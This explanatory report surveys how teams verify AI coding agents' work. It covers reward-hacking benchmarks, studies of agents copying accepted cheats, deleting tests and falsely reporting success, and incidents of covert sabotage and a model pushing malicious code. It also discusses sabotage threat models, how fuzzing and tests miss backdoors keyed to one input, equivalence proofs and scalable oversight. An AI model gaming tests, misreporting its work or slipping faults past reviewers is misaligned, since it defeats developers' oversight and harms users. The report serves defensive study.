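SpecBench measures how far visible tests overstate the quality of a finished program. Its 30 tasks range from a 1,500-line parser to a 110,000-line operating-system kernel. The visible tests mostly check features one at a time, while the held-out tests combine those features the way a user would. The "reward hacking gap" is the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate.

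Suppose an agent builds a database that passes 49 of 50 visible tests (98%) but only 55 of 100 held-out tests that combine features, a gap of 43 percentage points. A team that saw only the visible score would expect the database to fail about once in 50 uses, but it fails in nearly half of the uses that combine features.

A small gap would be normal even for honest work, because a test that combines several features fails if any of them fails. If each feature worked 98% of the time, independently, a test of three features would pass about 94% of the time (0.98³). At that rate, each test would have to combine about 30 features for the score to fall to 55%. A gap of 43 points therefore suggests that features that work alone fail when a program uses them together, or that some of them never really worked.

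Larger programs had larger gaps in the worst cases. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Program size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R-squared of 0.21), so a team can't use the trend to predict the gap for its own 100,000-line program.

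Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and held-out test results reward hacking, which is too broad. In one of their examples, an agent wrote separate code for each feature of a database. The database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that the code for joining tables had added. Zhao and colleagues write that this agent was not deliberately gaming anything, and that deliberate exploits were rare.

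SpecBench also tested an outside program, a C compiler that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had developed with a different test suite under continuous human supervision. The compiler scored 97.8% on SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% on the held-out ones. Almost the entire gap arose because the compiler accepted invalid programs, an error its original test suite had never checked for.

The gap is better understood as a measure of how misleading the visible score is, whatever the cause. A failed query affects a customer the same way whether the agent gamed a test or failed to connect two features, but the remedy depends on the cause. When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points for a database but rose by 25 points for the C compiler. A small gap also doesn't guarantee quality, since a program that fails every test has a gap of zero.

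### Agents that see others get away with it

On large projects, agents often read code and notes left by other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), a Harvard Business School preprint, examines whether gaming spreads through these materials. The experiments used ImpossibleBench problems in which one visible test was wrong. The instructions forbade editing tests or special-casing inputs, and told agents to write "ABORT" and explain if they couldn't complete a task.

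Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which gamed the test 7% of the time when it worked alone. Vaid then placed agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' submissions, labeled accepted or rejected. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

That comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because the records came from live teammates. Some problems are easier to cheat on than others, and those problems would lead to both more cheats in the record and more cheating by the agents that read it. In another experiment, Vaid controlled the number of accepted cheats directly.

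| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect is still large, but Luna started from 44%, not 4%. Much of this seems to come from a statement in the team's instructions that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance. When single agents received this statement without any example, 30 of 68 cheated. Without the statement, team agents with an empty record cheated in only 4 of 68 cases.

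Rejecting cheats only partly protected against further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record cheated too. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on their next problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record was empty. This difference largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

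The programmer Daine Mawer looked for the same effect in an ordinary project and did not find it (*Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, 2026). Mawer ran Claude Code 200 times on a small library that adds sales tax. Two tests assumed a 15% rate, but a third expected a price of 100 to become 116. An agent could pass all three without changing the tests only by special-casing that price. In some runs, the code already contained a special case for another price, with a comment saying a reviewer had approved it. No agent added a special case of its own.

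This doesn't contradict the Harvard results. Mawer used Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and the only Anthropic model Vaid tested, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Mawer's agents also worked alone, without a record of teammates' scores. Zero in 200 runs puts the rate below about 1.5%, but only for this one task and these models. Vaid cites another 2026 experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the company that made a model is a poor predictor of whether it will cheat.

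In all 80 runs where their code contained an old special case, Mawer's agents left it in place. This may be the more important result for a migration, because once someone merges code that games a test, it becomes part of the behavior the new version has to reproduce.

### Gaming and misleading reports in ordinary use

Most of these experiments set traps for agents, so their rates don't show how often agents mislead developers in everyday work. Zhang, at the research organization Transluce, looked for such behavior in 8,600 real sessions. Some came from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' sessions with coding agents, and the rest came from Transluce's staff. A language model judged each session against detailed rules, marking misconduct as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going directly into production.

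| Severe behavior | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling success | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Weakening monitoring or review without permission | 1.9% | 0.0% |

One agent was supposed to convert a set of tests after removing a feature. It deleted a test that kept failing, noted the deletion in its private reasoning, and told the user it had converted the tests.

Severe overselling occurred in about 1% of sessions across both collections, and the often-quoted figure of 2% applies only to SWE-chat. The collections involved different people, projects and models, so it isn't clear why their rates differ so much. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that SWE-chat covers early adopters working on public code and may be missing sessions whose results the developer threw away.

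Many developers read only the agent's closing summary. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these summaries with the recorded actions in SWE-chat's 5,851 sessions. On average, a summary referred to 9.4% of the actions. A model given only the summary reconstructed about a fifth of the types of action.

Coverage was low partly because the method let each claim match only one action, and the typical session had 59 actions and a summary with four claims. A summary that correctly reported renaming a function in 300 files would get credit for one edit. Summaries are also supposed to be shorter than the log, so 9.4% coverage isn't evidence of dishonesty.

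The false claims are more worrying. One agent wrote "All tests pass" after a session in which it had searched the test files but never run them. Another said it had pushed its changes to the shared repository when it hadn't. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich can't say how common such claims are, because their automated check agreed poorly with human judgment and was too lenient toward the agents. They found that the further an agent departed from its original plan, the more its summary resembled the plan instead of the work it had done.

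Agents also overstate how much they have read, which matters if a team uses them to review a large change. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 frontier agents to review collections of code or documents. In two thirds of the runs, the agent left some of the assigned files unopened, and in about four fifths of those it didn't tell the user. In runs with these misleading reports, agents missed planted defects almost twice as often as in runs where they opened every file.

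### Held-out tests

When Zhong and colleagues hid all the tests in their SWE-bench tasks from the agents, successful gaming fell almost to zero. But the agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks, because they could no longer use failing tests to find their mistakes. A team can keep most of that feedback by showing the agent some tests and hiding the rest.

In a migration, held-out tests can be easy to create because the old program's outputs serve as the expected results. Suppose a team records 10,000 outputs, shows the agent 8,000 chosen at random and holds out the other 2,000. A rounding fault that affects 1% of inputs would make about 80 visible tests and 20 held-out tests fail. Fixing the rounding rule would make them all pass, but special-casing the inputs that fail visible tests would leave the 20 or so held-out failures. SpecBench's held-out tests are harder than its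 visible ones, so a program can do worse on them even if the agent didn't game the visible tests. A random split has no such difference in difficulty, but it is less likely to include the unusual combinations that SpecBench tests on purpose.

Held-out tests miss some gaming. In EvilGenie, three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed both sets of tests because the held-out tests missed the same cases as the visible ones. A few legitimate solutions each failed a single held-out test because they were too slow or mishandled an unusual input. Once a team tells the agent which held-out cases failed, those cases are no longer held out, so the team needs a fresh set for the final check.

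### Tests the agent can't edit

A team can make the test files read-only, or restore the original files before the final run. This takes very little effort to set up. Zhong and colleagues found that it worked particularly well for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly gamed tests by editing them, and that it preserved performance on solvable tasks better than hiding the tests did. It doesn't prevent special-casing or hard-coding, because an agent can do both just by reading the tests.

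Locking tests against edits by the agent is harder during a refactor, because some tests have to change along with the code. Tests that use the program from outside, like Bun's, can stay locked throughout a migration. For the others, the agent can propose changes for someone else to approve, which takes time and gives reviewers more work.

### Permission to report failure

Giving agents an acceptable way to fail can reduce gaming. Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and flag a task for a human. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this reduced GPT-5's rate of gaming from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Performance on solvable tasks dropped slightly. A team also needs someone to read the flags, some of which will come from agents that gave up too early.

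Clearer instructions can also reduce gaming. On the conflicting contest problems, GPT-5 gamed the tests 92% of the time when the prompt asked it to pass them all without modifying them. A stricter prompt, which told it to stop and explain any faulty test, reduced this to 1%. With the same strict prompt, o3 still gamed the tests 33% of the time.

Instructions alone don't reliably prevent cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested increasingly strict warnings on 22 models solving cybersecurity puzzles. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still cheated under the strictest warning and four cheated more than before. Vaid's agents had a clear rule and permission to abort, yet most of the GPT-5.6 Luna agents that saw an accepted cheat copied it.

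Vaid's experiments also suggest that teams shouldn't tell agents that passing the visible tests is enough for acceptance. Vaid recommends labeling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Honest agents can also help by warning their teammates early. After the same warning from a teammate, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't label a cheat as accepted, compared with 82% when it did.

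### Inspecting changes to tests

Some checks on test changes need no AI. A script can list every deleted, skipped or edited test for a reviewer to read first. In a refactoring, the team can run the edited tests on the old program where the interface still allows it. If the agent changed the expected price of the 101-cent item to 51, the edited test will fail on the old Python version. Planting faults in the code before and after the change can reveal tests that still pass but no longer check much.

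Special-casing doesn't change the tests, so detecting it requires inspecting the program itself. Language models do this well on small programs. In EvilGenie, GPT-5 caught every case of gaming on the well-posed problems and raised one false alarm, although the whole experiment contained only 12 confirmed cases of misbehavior. Detection is harder in larger codebases. Zhong and colleagues report that AI monitors caught 86% to 89% of solutions that passed by gaming the tests on contest problems, but only 42% to 65% on the more realistic SWE-bench tasks.

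A monitor can also read the agent's reasoning and its record of commands, which is how Transluce found the deleted test. This works only while agents write down what they are doing. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers included such a monitor's verdicts in the training reward. Under strong training pressure, the agents kept gaming the tests but stopped revealing it in their reasoning.

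## What the checks can rule out if an agent sabotages code

Sabotage means deliberately introducing harmful behavior, or weakening a safeguard, while appearing to do the task. In early tests, Anthropic examined whether Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could insert subtle bugs into a codebase over time without detection. Most evidence about how well tests and reviewers work comes from honest mistakes, and much of it is less applicable to an agent that is trying to do harm.

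### Error, gaming and sabotage

Suppose three agents each leave a fault in the shop's half-price function. The first makes an error because it doesn't notice that Python and TypeScript round halves differently. The second can't get the test at 101 cents to pass, so it adds a line that handles only that price. It is gaming the test, and the wrong prices elsewhere are a by-product. The third adds a line that sets the price to zero for one customer number. It does this to give that customer free goods, and it needs the tests to pass only so that the team will release the code.

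The difference in aim matters most when the team improves its checks. Better tests expose more errors and are harder to game because the agent has to special-case more inputs, but a saboteur can respond by choosing a different fault that the tests still miss.

Mutation scores, judges' miss rates and counts of past regressions all describe average behavior. If a team's checks catch 95 of every 100 faults that agents make by accident, an accidental fault has a 5% chance of surviving. An agent that could predict which faults would survive, and chose one of those, would succeed every time. A real saboteur's chance would probably lie between 5% and 100%, but nobody can work it out from a record of accidents. A long history of good work has the same weakness, since a saboteur might do a thousand tasks properly and sabotage only the next one.

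Random sampling can still detect common differences in behavior when an agent sabotages code. Suppose the team first freezes the new code, then draws 2,000 inputs at random from real use and compares the two versions on them. If the versions differ in 1% of uses, the chance of missing every difference is 0.99^2,000, or about 2 in a billion. This holds regardless of who introduced the difference or why, provided that the agent couldn't know the sample in advance and the program behaves the same way in the test as in real use. The second condition fails if, for example, the code is written to change its behavior on a date after the test.

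A sample of 2,000 inputs can rule out widespread harm, but not harm aimed at one customer. If the two versions behave differently in one use in a million, the sample has only a 0.2% chance of revealing the difference.

### Searching for a difference on a single input

Customer numbers are often stored as 64-bit integers, which have 2^64 possible values, about 18 quintillion. If two versions differ on only one of them, the chance that 100 billion blind random inputs include it is roughly

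100,000,000,000 / 2^64 ≈ 5.4 × 10^−9

or 5 in a billion. The Bun team's fuzzers made the same number of runs. At a billion inputs a second, a blind search would need about 405 years for an even chance of finding the value. The size of the number makes an enormous difference:

| Size of the number | Possible values | Chance that 100 billion random inputs include one particular value |
|---|---|---|
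| 32 bits | 4.3 billion | Almost 100% |
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 8.7% |
| 48 bits | 281 trillion | 0.036% |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 0.00000054% |

After 100 billion matching results, the 3/n rule puts the share of inputs that produce different results below 3 in 100 billion. That bound is still correct if someone has sabotaged the code, but it no longer measures the danger. Users will rarely trigger an accidental fault that affects so few inputs, but a person who knows the special customer number can enter it at any time.

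Coverage-guided fuzzing can need far fewer tries than blind search. If the program compares the number one byte at a time, each correct byte leads to new code, and the fuzzer keeps the input that got there. It then needs about 2,000 random tries, an average of 256 for each of the eight bytes. If the program compares all 64 bits in one step, a partly correct input reaches no new code, so coverage alone can't guide the fuzzer. Some fuzzers therefore record the values that a program compares and copy them into new inputs. Even these can get stuck on calculations that scramble their input, such as the checksums in ordinary file formats, because a nearly correct input then looks no different from any other wrong one. The final report is the same whether the fuzzer got stuck or there was nothing to find.

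Symbolic execution handles such a one-step comparison easily. If a line applies only to customer 7,305,118,264, that number appears in the formula, and the solver finds it almost immediately. Programs with many paths are harder to check. Forty independent branches can produce 2^40 paths, more than a trillion, and loops add more. Solvers also usually can't find an input that produces a given cryptographic hash, because these hashes are designed to prevent that. A symbolic execution tool can at least list the paths it didn't finish, so the team knows where it has no result.

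A proof of equivalence covers all 2^64 values. If the two versions of the code differ on even one of them, the theorem is false, and a sound checker will reject every attempted proof of it. For the code it covers, a proof therefore rules out deliberate differences as reliably as accidental ones.

Proofs often cover only part of a change. In the sample of Linux refactorings, DiffKemp confirmed equivalence for only half of the functions whose behavior was unchanged. If a team proves 95% of its functions equivalent and only tests the other 5%, equivalence isn't guaranteed for the tested functions. In a language like C, a fault in that 5% can also overwrite data that the proved functions depend on.

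### Equivalence to a trusted program

A proof of equivalence can exclude harms that nobody thought to look for. If people trust the old program and the new one does exactly the same things, the new one can't do anything harmful that the old one didn't. The argument has four premises:

1. The reference program is trustworthy, meaning that it doesn't do the harm on any permitted input.
2. The observables include the harm, so that if it occurs, it appears in the behavior that the checker compares.
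3. The checker is sound, so it never accepts two programs that differ on a permitted input.
4. The deployed program is identical to the one that the checker accepted.

Suppose the deployed program caused the harm on some permitted input. The checked program would then cause it too (premise 4), and the harm would appear in its observable behavior (premise 2). The reference program would therefore behave the same way on that input (premise 3), which contradicts premise 1. The argument is valid, so its strength depends on whether the premises are true.

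A faithful translation preserves any harm the old program already does, including a backdoor that somebody planted years ago. Two of the C programs that Heimdall translated leaked kernel memory addresses, and a strictly equivalent Rust version would have leaked them too.

In a project that agents change every day, last week's version may itself be agent work that nobody checked. Comparing today's version with it shows only that the latest change added nothing new. To rely on the argument, the team needs an unbroken series of equivalence results going back to a version there is good reason to trust. Each result must establish full equivalence, since partial equivalence doesn't carry over from one step to the next. The team also has to keep the trusted version where the agent can't edit it.

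A function that halves a price could return the right price and also send the customer's address to a stranger. A checker that compared only return values would accept it. The checker would also have to compare network traffic to rule out this harm, and running time to rule out timing leaks.

Comparing two programs only on well-formed requests is reasonable when the concern is accidents, but an attacker can send anything, so a check for sabotage has to cover every input the program will accept from outside. Assumptions about the environment also limit what a check can rule out. Heimdall's proofs, for example, can't exclude a harm that happens only when a kernel helper function fails.

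Adding observables also makes honest changes fail. If running time has to match exactly, no speedup can pass. One-sided rules can help. The team could require that the new version contact no server the old one didn't, which a faster program can satisfy.

**The checker.** Tests and AI judges aren't sound in this sense, because both can accept programs that differ. Proof tools are meant to be sound, but they contain bugs. A solver bug seldom matters when the agent's faults are accidental, because a mistake would have to coincide with the bug. But a sabotaging agent could look for such a bug and exploit it. R2C2 relies on a small proof checker, which helps here because people can examine a small program thoroughly.

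A sound checker gives no protection if the team counts a missing result as a pass. Zafar (2026) writes in *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked* that most agent setups Zafar has seen do this, for example when a test step times out and nothing has officially failed. Loom, a code-analysis server that Zafar builds for agents, separates claims it has confirmed or refuted from those it labels "not established". If its index shows no caller for a function, Loom doesn't mark the function as unused, because the index can miss calls.

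The records of a check also need protection. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, recommends treating an agent's transcripts and other outputs as untrusted input, and treating the systems that record and display them as critical to security.

### From the checked source to the running program

The fourth premise can fail without malice. In Bun, a necessary call ran in debug builds but was missing from the release builds that users received. A team that checked only the debug build would have had a result that was correct for that build but did not apply to the release.

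Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described a deliberate version of the problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He imagined changing a compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the program that logs users in. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would see this change, so a second change made the compiler detect when it was compiling its own source code and add both changes to the new compiler. After compiling this version once, Thompson could restore the original source. Both programs' source code would then be clean, but the compiled login program would still accept the secret password.

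A proof about the login program's source code would still be true but would offer no protection. R2C2's proofs have the same limit because their users have to trust the compilers.

David A. Wheeler developed a reply called diverse double-compiling. Suppose A is the compiler that a team uses, S is its published source code, and A's makers say that they produced A by compiling S with A itself. The test has three steps:

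1. Compile S with an unrelated compiler, T. The result, B, contains different machine code from A, because T translates programs differently. It should still behave like A, since both come from S.
2. Compile S again, this time with B, to produce C.
3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

If A is honest, A and B behave the same way, so they turn S into the same file and C is identical to A. If A contains Thompson's changes and T doesn't, C will lack them and the files will differ. The method requires a compiler that always produces the same output from the same source. T can have ordinary faults, as long as it contains no hidden changes that affect S or the compiler built from it. Wheeler applied the method to several compilers, including the widely used GCC. A match shows that the compiler corresponds to its source code, but people still have to check that source for harmful code.

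Reproducible builds address tampering that happens later, during the build. Several parties build a program from the same source code with the same tools and compare the resulting files. If someone has tampered with one of the build machines, its file won't match the others. Getting identical files takes work, because many builds record the date or the name of a folder. The method fails if every party uses the same compromised compiler, so it complements diverse double-compiling.

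A team can also extend the equivalence check to the machine code, as the seL4 researchers did for most of their kernel. The team then has to trust another checker instead of the compiler. Whichever method it uses, the team should build the release from the exact version it checked, on a machine that the agent can't change.

### When a change is meant to add behavior

The trusted-reference argument covers only the behavior that is supposed to stay the same. If the shop asks an agent to add discount codes, the team can require the new program to handle orders without a code exactly as the old one did. Orders with a code are supposed to produce different prices, so comparison with the old program can't show whether the new prices are right, and it wouldn't catch a code that made everything free.

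A specification can rule out particular harms in the new part. If the team proves that no discount code takes more than half off a price, it has ruled out free orders. It would need a separate rule to prevent a discount code from revealing another customer's address. A specification rules out only the harms that somebody thought to describe, whereas equivalence rules out every new harm that would show up in the observables.

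The team therefore has to exempt from comparison only the orders whose behavior is meant to change. If it exempts every order because the checkout page has changed, the comparison no longer protects customers who never use a code. As with bug fixes, it helps to do any restructuring first, in a separate change.

Someone also has to decide whether each remaining difference is intended. If the suspected agent explains a difference, the team can use the explanation to find the relevant code but shouldn't count it as evidence that the difference is harmless.

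### How far the worry is warranted now

Anthropic studied covert sabotage, in which a model secretly changes the work instead of refusing or objecting. In a simulated AI company, one model secretly altered an experiment, let the run appear successful, and disclosed the change only when asked directly. Several other models also made unauthorized changes but reported them. Such scenarios show that a model can behave this way, but not how often it happens in ordinary work.

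In a more serious incident, the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and the model's usual cyber safeguards turned off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. This is a case of a model trying to get harmful code past a human reviewer, but it is weak evidence about agents doing routine maintenance because the model had been given a hacking task. Newer models behaved better, and Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

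Rein writes that current AI systems still seem relatively bad at concealing misbehavior, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning. This is somewhat reassuring, but incidents that left no evidence would be missing from the record.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight. It acknowledges that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes, and that models may detect tests more often.

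METR, an organization that evaluates the risks of AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's reasoning several times. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". It was more confident in this conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. It also noted minor misbehavior that Anthropic's assessment had missed.

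METR's October review covers Anthropic's August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the report's low risk rating as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

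If the risk is low mainly because models have limited capability, the reassurance will weaken as they improve. It also applies only to catastrophic harm, so it doesn't rule out agents deliberately putting smaller faults into code.

### A test of the public claims about Claude

In late November 2026, Pietro Schirano accused Claude models on X of trying to sabotage work "at every stage", and published a tool that hands research tasks to other models. Two days later, another user posted training curves from Claude and Google's Gemini as confirmation, in a post that received 1.2 million views. MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026) reports that Anthropic denied training Claude to sabotage work. But the company admitted that in June it had hidden limits on research in its model Fable 5.

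Xinya Du tested whether Claude Code works differently depending on what people say they will do with its code. Du (2026), in *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?*, kept the model and the tasks the same and changed only the description around them. The expanded study, which Zafar describes, has 855 sessions and four versions of the prompt:

- the task alone
- a statement that the code will become training data for a new model
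- the same statement, plus a warning that no human will review the code
- the training-data statement, plus a promise that a staff engineer will review every line and sign off by name

One task was to rewrite part of a neural network as faster code for graphics processors. A session passed only if the new code compiled, matched the reference program on fresh random inputs and ran faster. The other was to repair a planted bug in nanoGPT, a small program for training language models. Du ran the repaired script and checked whether its validation loss, a measure of prediction error, fell within the range for the original script.

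*Claude-Sabotage* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an early version of the experiment with 295 sessions of Claude Opus 5.5 and three prompts. *Claude Code、タスク指示文の影響を予備検証* (らぼまる, 2026) reproduces passages in which Du reports that the pass rate on the graphics-processor task fell from 0.92 with the plain prompt to 0.69 with the full framing. When Du repeated the experiment on 36 other network designs, the gap shrank to 7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 25% worse to 11% better.

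With a 60-minute time limit, about nine in ten sessions passed under every prompt. Sessions in which the agent expected no human review took 25% longer and 22% more turns than those with the plain prompt. The first experiment stopped sessions after 20 minutes, which affected some prompts more than others, so that limit may explain part of the original gap. Claude Code repaired the nanoGPT bug in all 162 sessions.

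These results are evidence against the claim that Claude usually ruins AI research. If the 162 repairs were a random sample of similar tasks, the true failure rate would be below about 2%. But all the repairs were for the same planted bug, and every session found the same fix, so the task was probably too easy to reveal a difference between the prompts.

Du points out that an agent that is sandbagging, or deliberately making less effort, should do less work, but the agent did more in these sessions. It may have spent longer checking its code, but Du leaves the cause open. Extra work is weaker evidence against sabotage in general, because adding a harmful change can also take effort.

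The plain prompt already asked for AI development work, so comparing the four prompts would not reveal whether Claude sabotaged all such work equally. The high pass rates rule out frequent, obvious failures, but the scoring could miss smaller harms. In the early version, the repaired nanoGPT scripts had a loss of 1.461 and any loss up to 1.511 passed, so a script could have been about 3% worse without failing. The random inputs used to test the GPU code would expose errors that affect many inputs, but would almost certainly miss a difference that occurs only for a single 64-bit value.

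## Scalable oversight: reducing what reviewers must trust

Most teams can't read everything their agents write, whether or not they suspect sabotage. In a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 140 of 202 developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents' code. Scalable oversight researchers look for ways to supervise this work without reading all of it.

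### A limited budget of attention

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives an early statement of the problem, using a robot that cleans an office. The robot's goal is to leave the office in a state the owner would be happy with after inspecting it for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that for every training example, so developers train the robot on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot can pass that check by hiding the mess under a rug. The paper suggests combining a few thorough inspections with many quick checks, and learning when the quick checks are reliable. For a coding agent, a test suite is a quick check of this kind.

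Later definitions emphasize skill more than time. Bowman and colleagues (2022) described scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform people at most skills a task requires. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* argues that the volume of AI output will overwhelm overseers long before its difficulty does. Large refactorings fit that argument because a competent programmer could follow almost any single line of one.

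Many proposals assume that checking work is easier than producing it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) supports this assumption with an analogy from computer science. Finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take an extremely long time, but anyone can check a proposed trip by following it. The paper proposes using AI assistants to help people evaluate more capable agents, which could then help evaluate the next ones. It leaves open whether errors would accumulate from one agent to the next.

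*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that, for coding agents, reliably verifying a complex solution has become harder than generating it. Tests take few resources to run but cover only a little of what people want. AI judges cover more, but a stronger model can exploit them. Expert reviewers judge faithfully by what people want and are hard to fool, but there are too few of them.

These positions are compatible because one concerns whether a trip visits every point, which has an exact definition, and the other concerns whether a new checkout page is what the shop wanted, which does not.

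### Why equivalence is a special case

Equivalence has an exact definition once people have chosen the permitted inputs and observables, with the old program as the standard. Evidence for or against equivalence can also be easy to check. One input is enough to show that two versions differ, and anybody can run both versions on it to confirm the difference. If the versions are equivalent, the agent can supply a proof, and a small program can check each step without knowing how the agent found the proof.

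The checker can therefore stay simple as agents become more capable, and R2C2 already relies on a small proof checker. The team can require the agent to supply the proof and treat the code as unverified if the agent can't, so the team doesn't need an algorithm that decides every case.

Most oversight problems lack this advantage. Theorists have shown that a weak verifier can check some claims by a far more powerful prover, but *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) notes that these classical results don't carry over to computations that consult an arbitrary outside source of answers. Its example of a task that needs oversight is using hundreds of pages of records to decide which laws a company has broken. No existing program defines the right answer for this task.

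### Separating the two kinds of edit

A team could use this advantage by having agents submit edits that preserve behavior separately from edits that change it. The process would have six steps:

1. People choose the reference program, the permitted inputs and the observables, and store them where the agent can't change them.
2. The agent divides its work into commits and labels each one as preserving or changing behavior.
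3. A checker compares the versions before and after each preserving commit. It returns a proof, a counterexample or no verdict.
4. If the checker finds a counterexample, the agent corrects the commit or resubmits the edit as an intended change.
5. If the checker returns no verdict, the team runs differential tests and lists the code as unverified.
6. People read all the intended changes, then as much of the unverified code as they can, starting with whatever could do the most harm.

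The team doesn't have to trust the agent's labels. If the agent labels a price change as a refactoring, no valid proof of equivalence will exist. If it labels a harmless renaming as an intended change, a person wastes a few minutes reading it. The weak point is step 5, where a mislabeled change could pass the tests. An agent could also hide a harmful edit among thousands labeled as intended changes, so the team should limit the size of those commits.

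If the agent restructures a program before adding a feature, it has cleaner code to extend, but the reviewer has to read the feature in code that nobody has read. When the old and restructured versions use the same language, the agent can instead add the feature to the old code, which the reviewer knows, and restructure afterward. A proof then shows that the restructuring preserved the program's behavior, including the new feature.

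Tools have separated refactoring from other edits for years. *Understanding Code Change with Micro-Changes* (2024) describes one that hides refactoring edits from the reviewer and another, RAID, that reduced the effort of reviewing refactorings in a field study with eight developers. Such tools recognize only known operations. *How Much Can a Behavior-Preserving Changeset Be Decomposed into Refactoring Operations?* (2025) examines their main limitation: some edits preserve behavior without matching any known operation. An equivalence proof can cover these edits because it doesn't depend on recognizing the kind of edit.

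### An invented example

Suppose an agent changes 100,000 lines of the shop's software and a reviewer reads 300 lines an hour. All the numbers here are invented.

| Part of the change | Lines | Hours to read |
|---|---|---|
| Restructured, with a proof of equivalence | 90,000 | 300 |
| Restructured, with tests only | 9,000 | 30 |
| Intended changes in behavior | 1,000 | 3.3 |
| Total | 100,000 | 333 |

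Reading everything would take more than 320 hours, while reading only the intended changes would take 3.3 hours. Reading the unverified code as well would bring the total to about 33 hours, a tenth of the full review. Someone also has to read the theorem and its assumptions, but those should be much shorter than the code.

The 90% share is optimistic, given how many harmless Linux refactorings DiffKemp failed to confirm. If the agent could prove only 50,000 lines, 49,000 would be unverified and take 163 hours to read.

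The 9,000 tested lines carry most of the remaining risk of accidental regressions. If the agent left ten faults there and the tests caught eight, two would reach users. The risk from sabotage is harder to estimate because an agent could choose which code goes unproved, for example by making a function too complicated for the checker. Spot checks help little against a single bad line, since reading 900 of the 9,000 lines at random takes three hours and has only a 10% chance of including it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues more generally that a limited amount of expensive checking will probably prevent harm in the average case but may miss rare failures.

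A stricter rule would require code that handles money, permissions or secrets to have either a proof or a human reader. The team could also return unproved code to the agent and ask for simpler steps. For the code that remains unproved, AI tools can suggest where to look. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) presents ARCTIC, a system that infers what the developer wanted, flags where the agent's work departs from it and highlights risky code. Because these signals are model judgments, they can help reviewers decide what to read first but not what is safe to skip.

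Reviewers' attention also seems to decline as they review more agent code. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their inline comments fell by 22%. In the same projects, approval of human-written pull requests declined. Better agent code could explain some of the rise, but the pattern is a reason not to ask people to review thousands of lines that a proof could cover.

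### Edits that are hard to separate

One objection to the proposal is that some edits can't be separated. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim et al., 2026) gives the example of a program that keeps a list of storage systems and the name of the default one. One edit replaces `local` with `sqlite` in the list, and another changes the default to `sqlite`. Applying either edit alone makes the program fail when it starts.

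RucTangle, an automated tool, uses an AI agent to sort a patch into commits by purpose and put them in order. Ordinary software then applies the commits one at a time and checks that the project's tests still load. If they don't, the tool tries another order, then has the agent revise the grouping, and finally merges neighboring commits. The final code has to be identical to what the original patch produces, so a mistaken grouping can't introduce a new fault.

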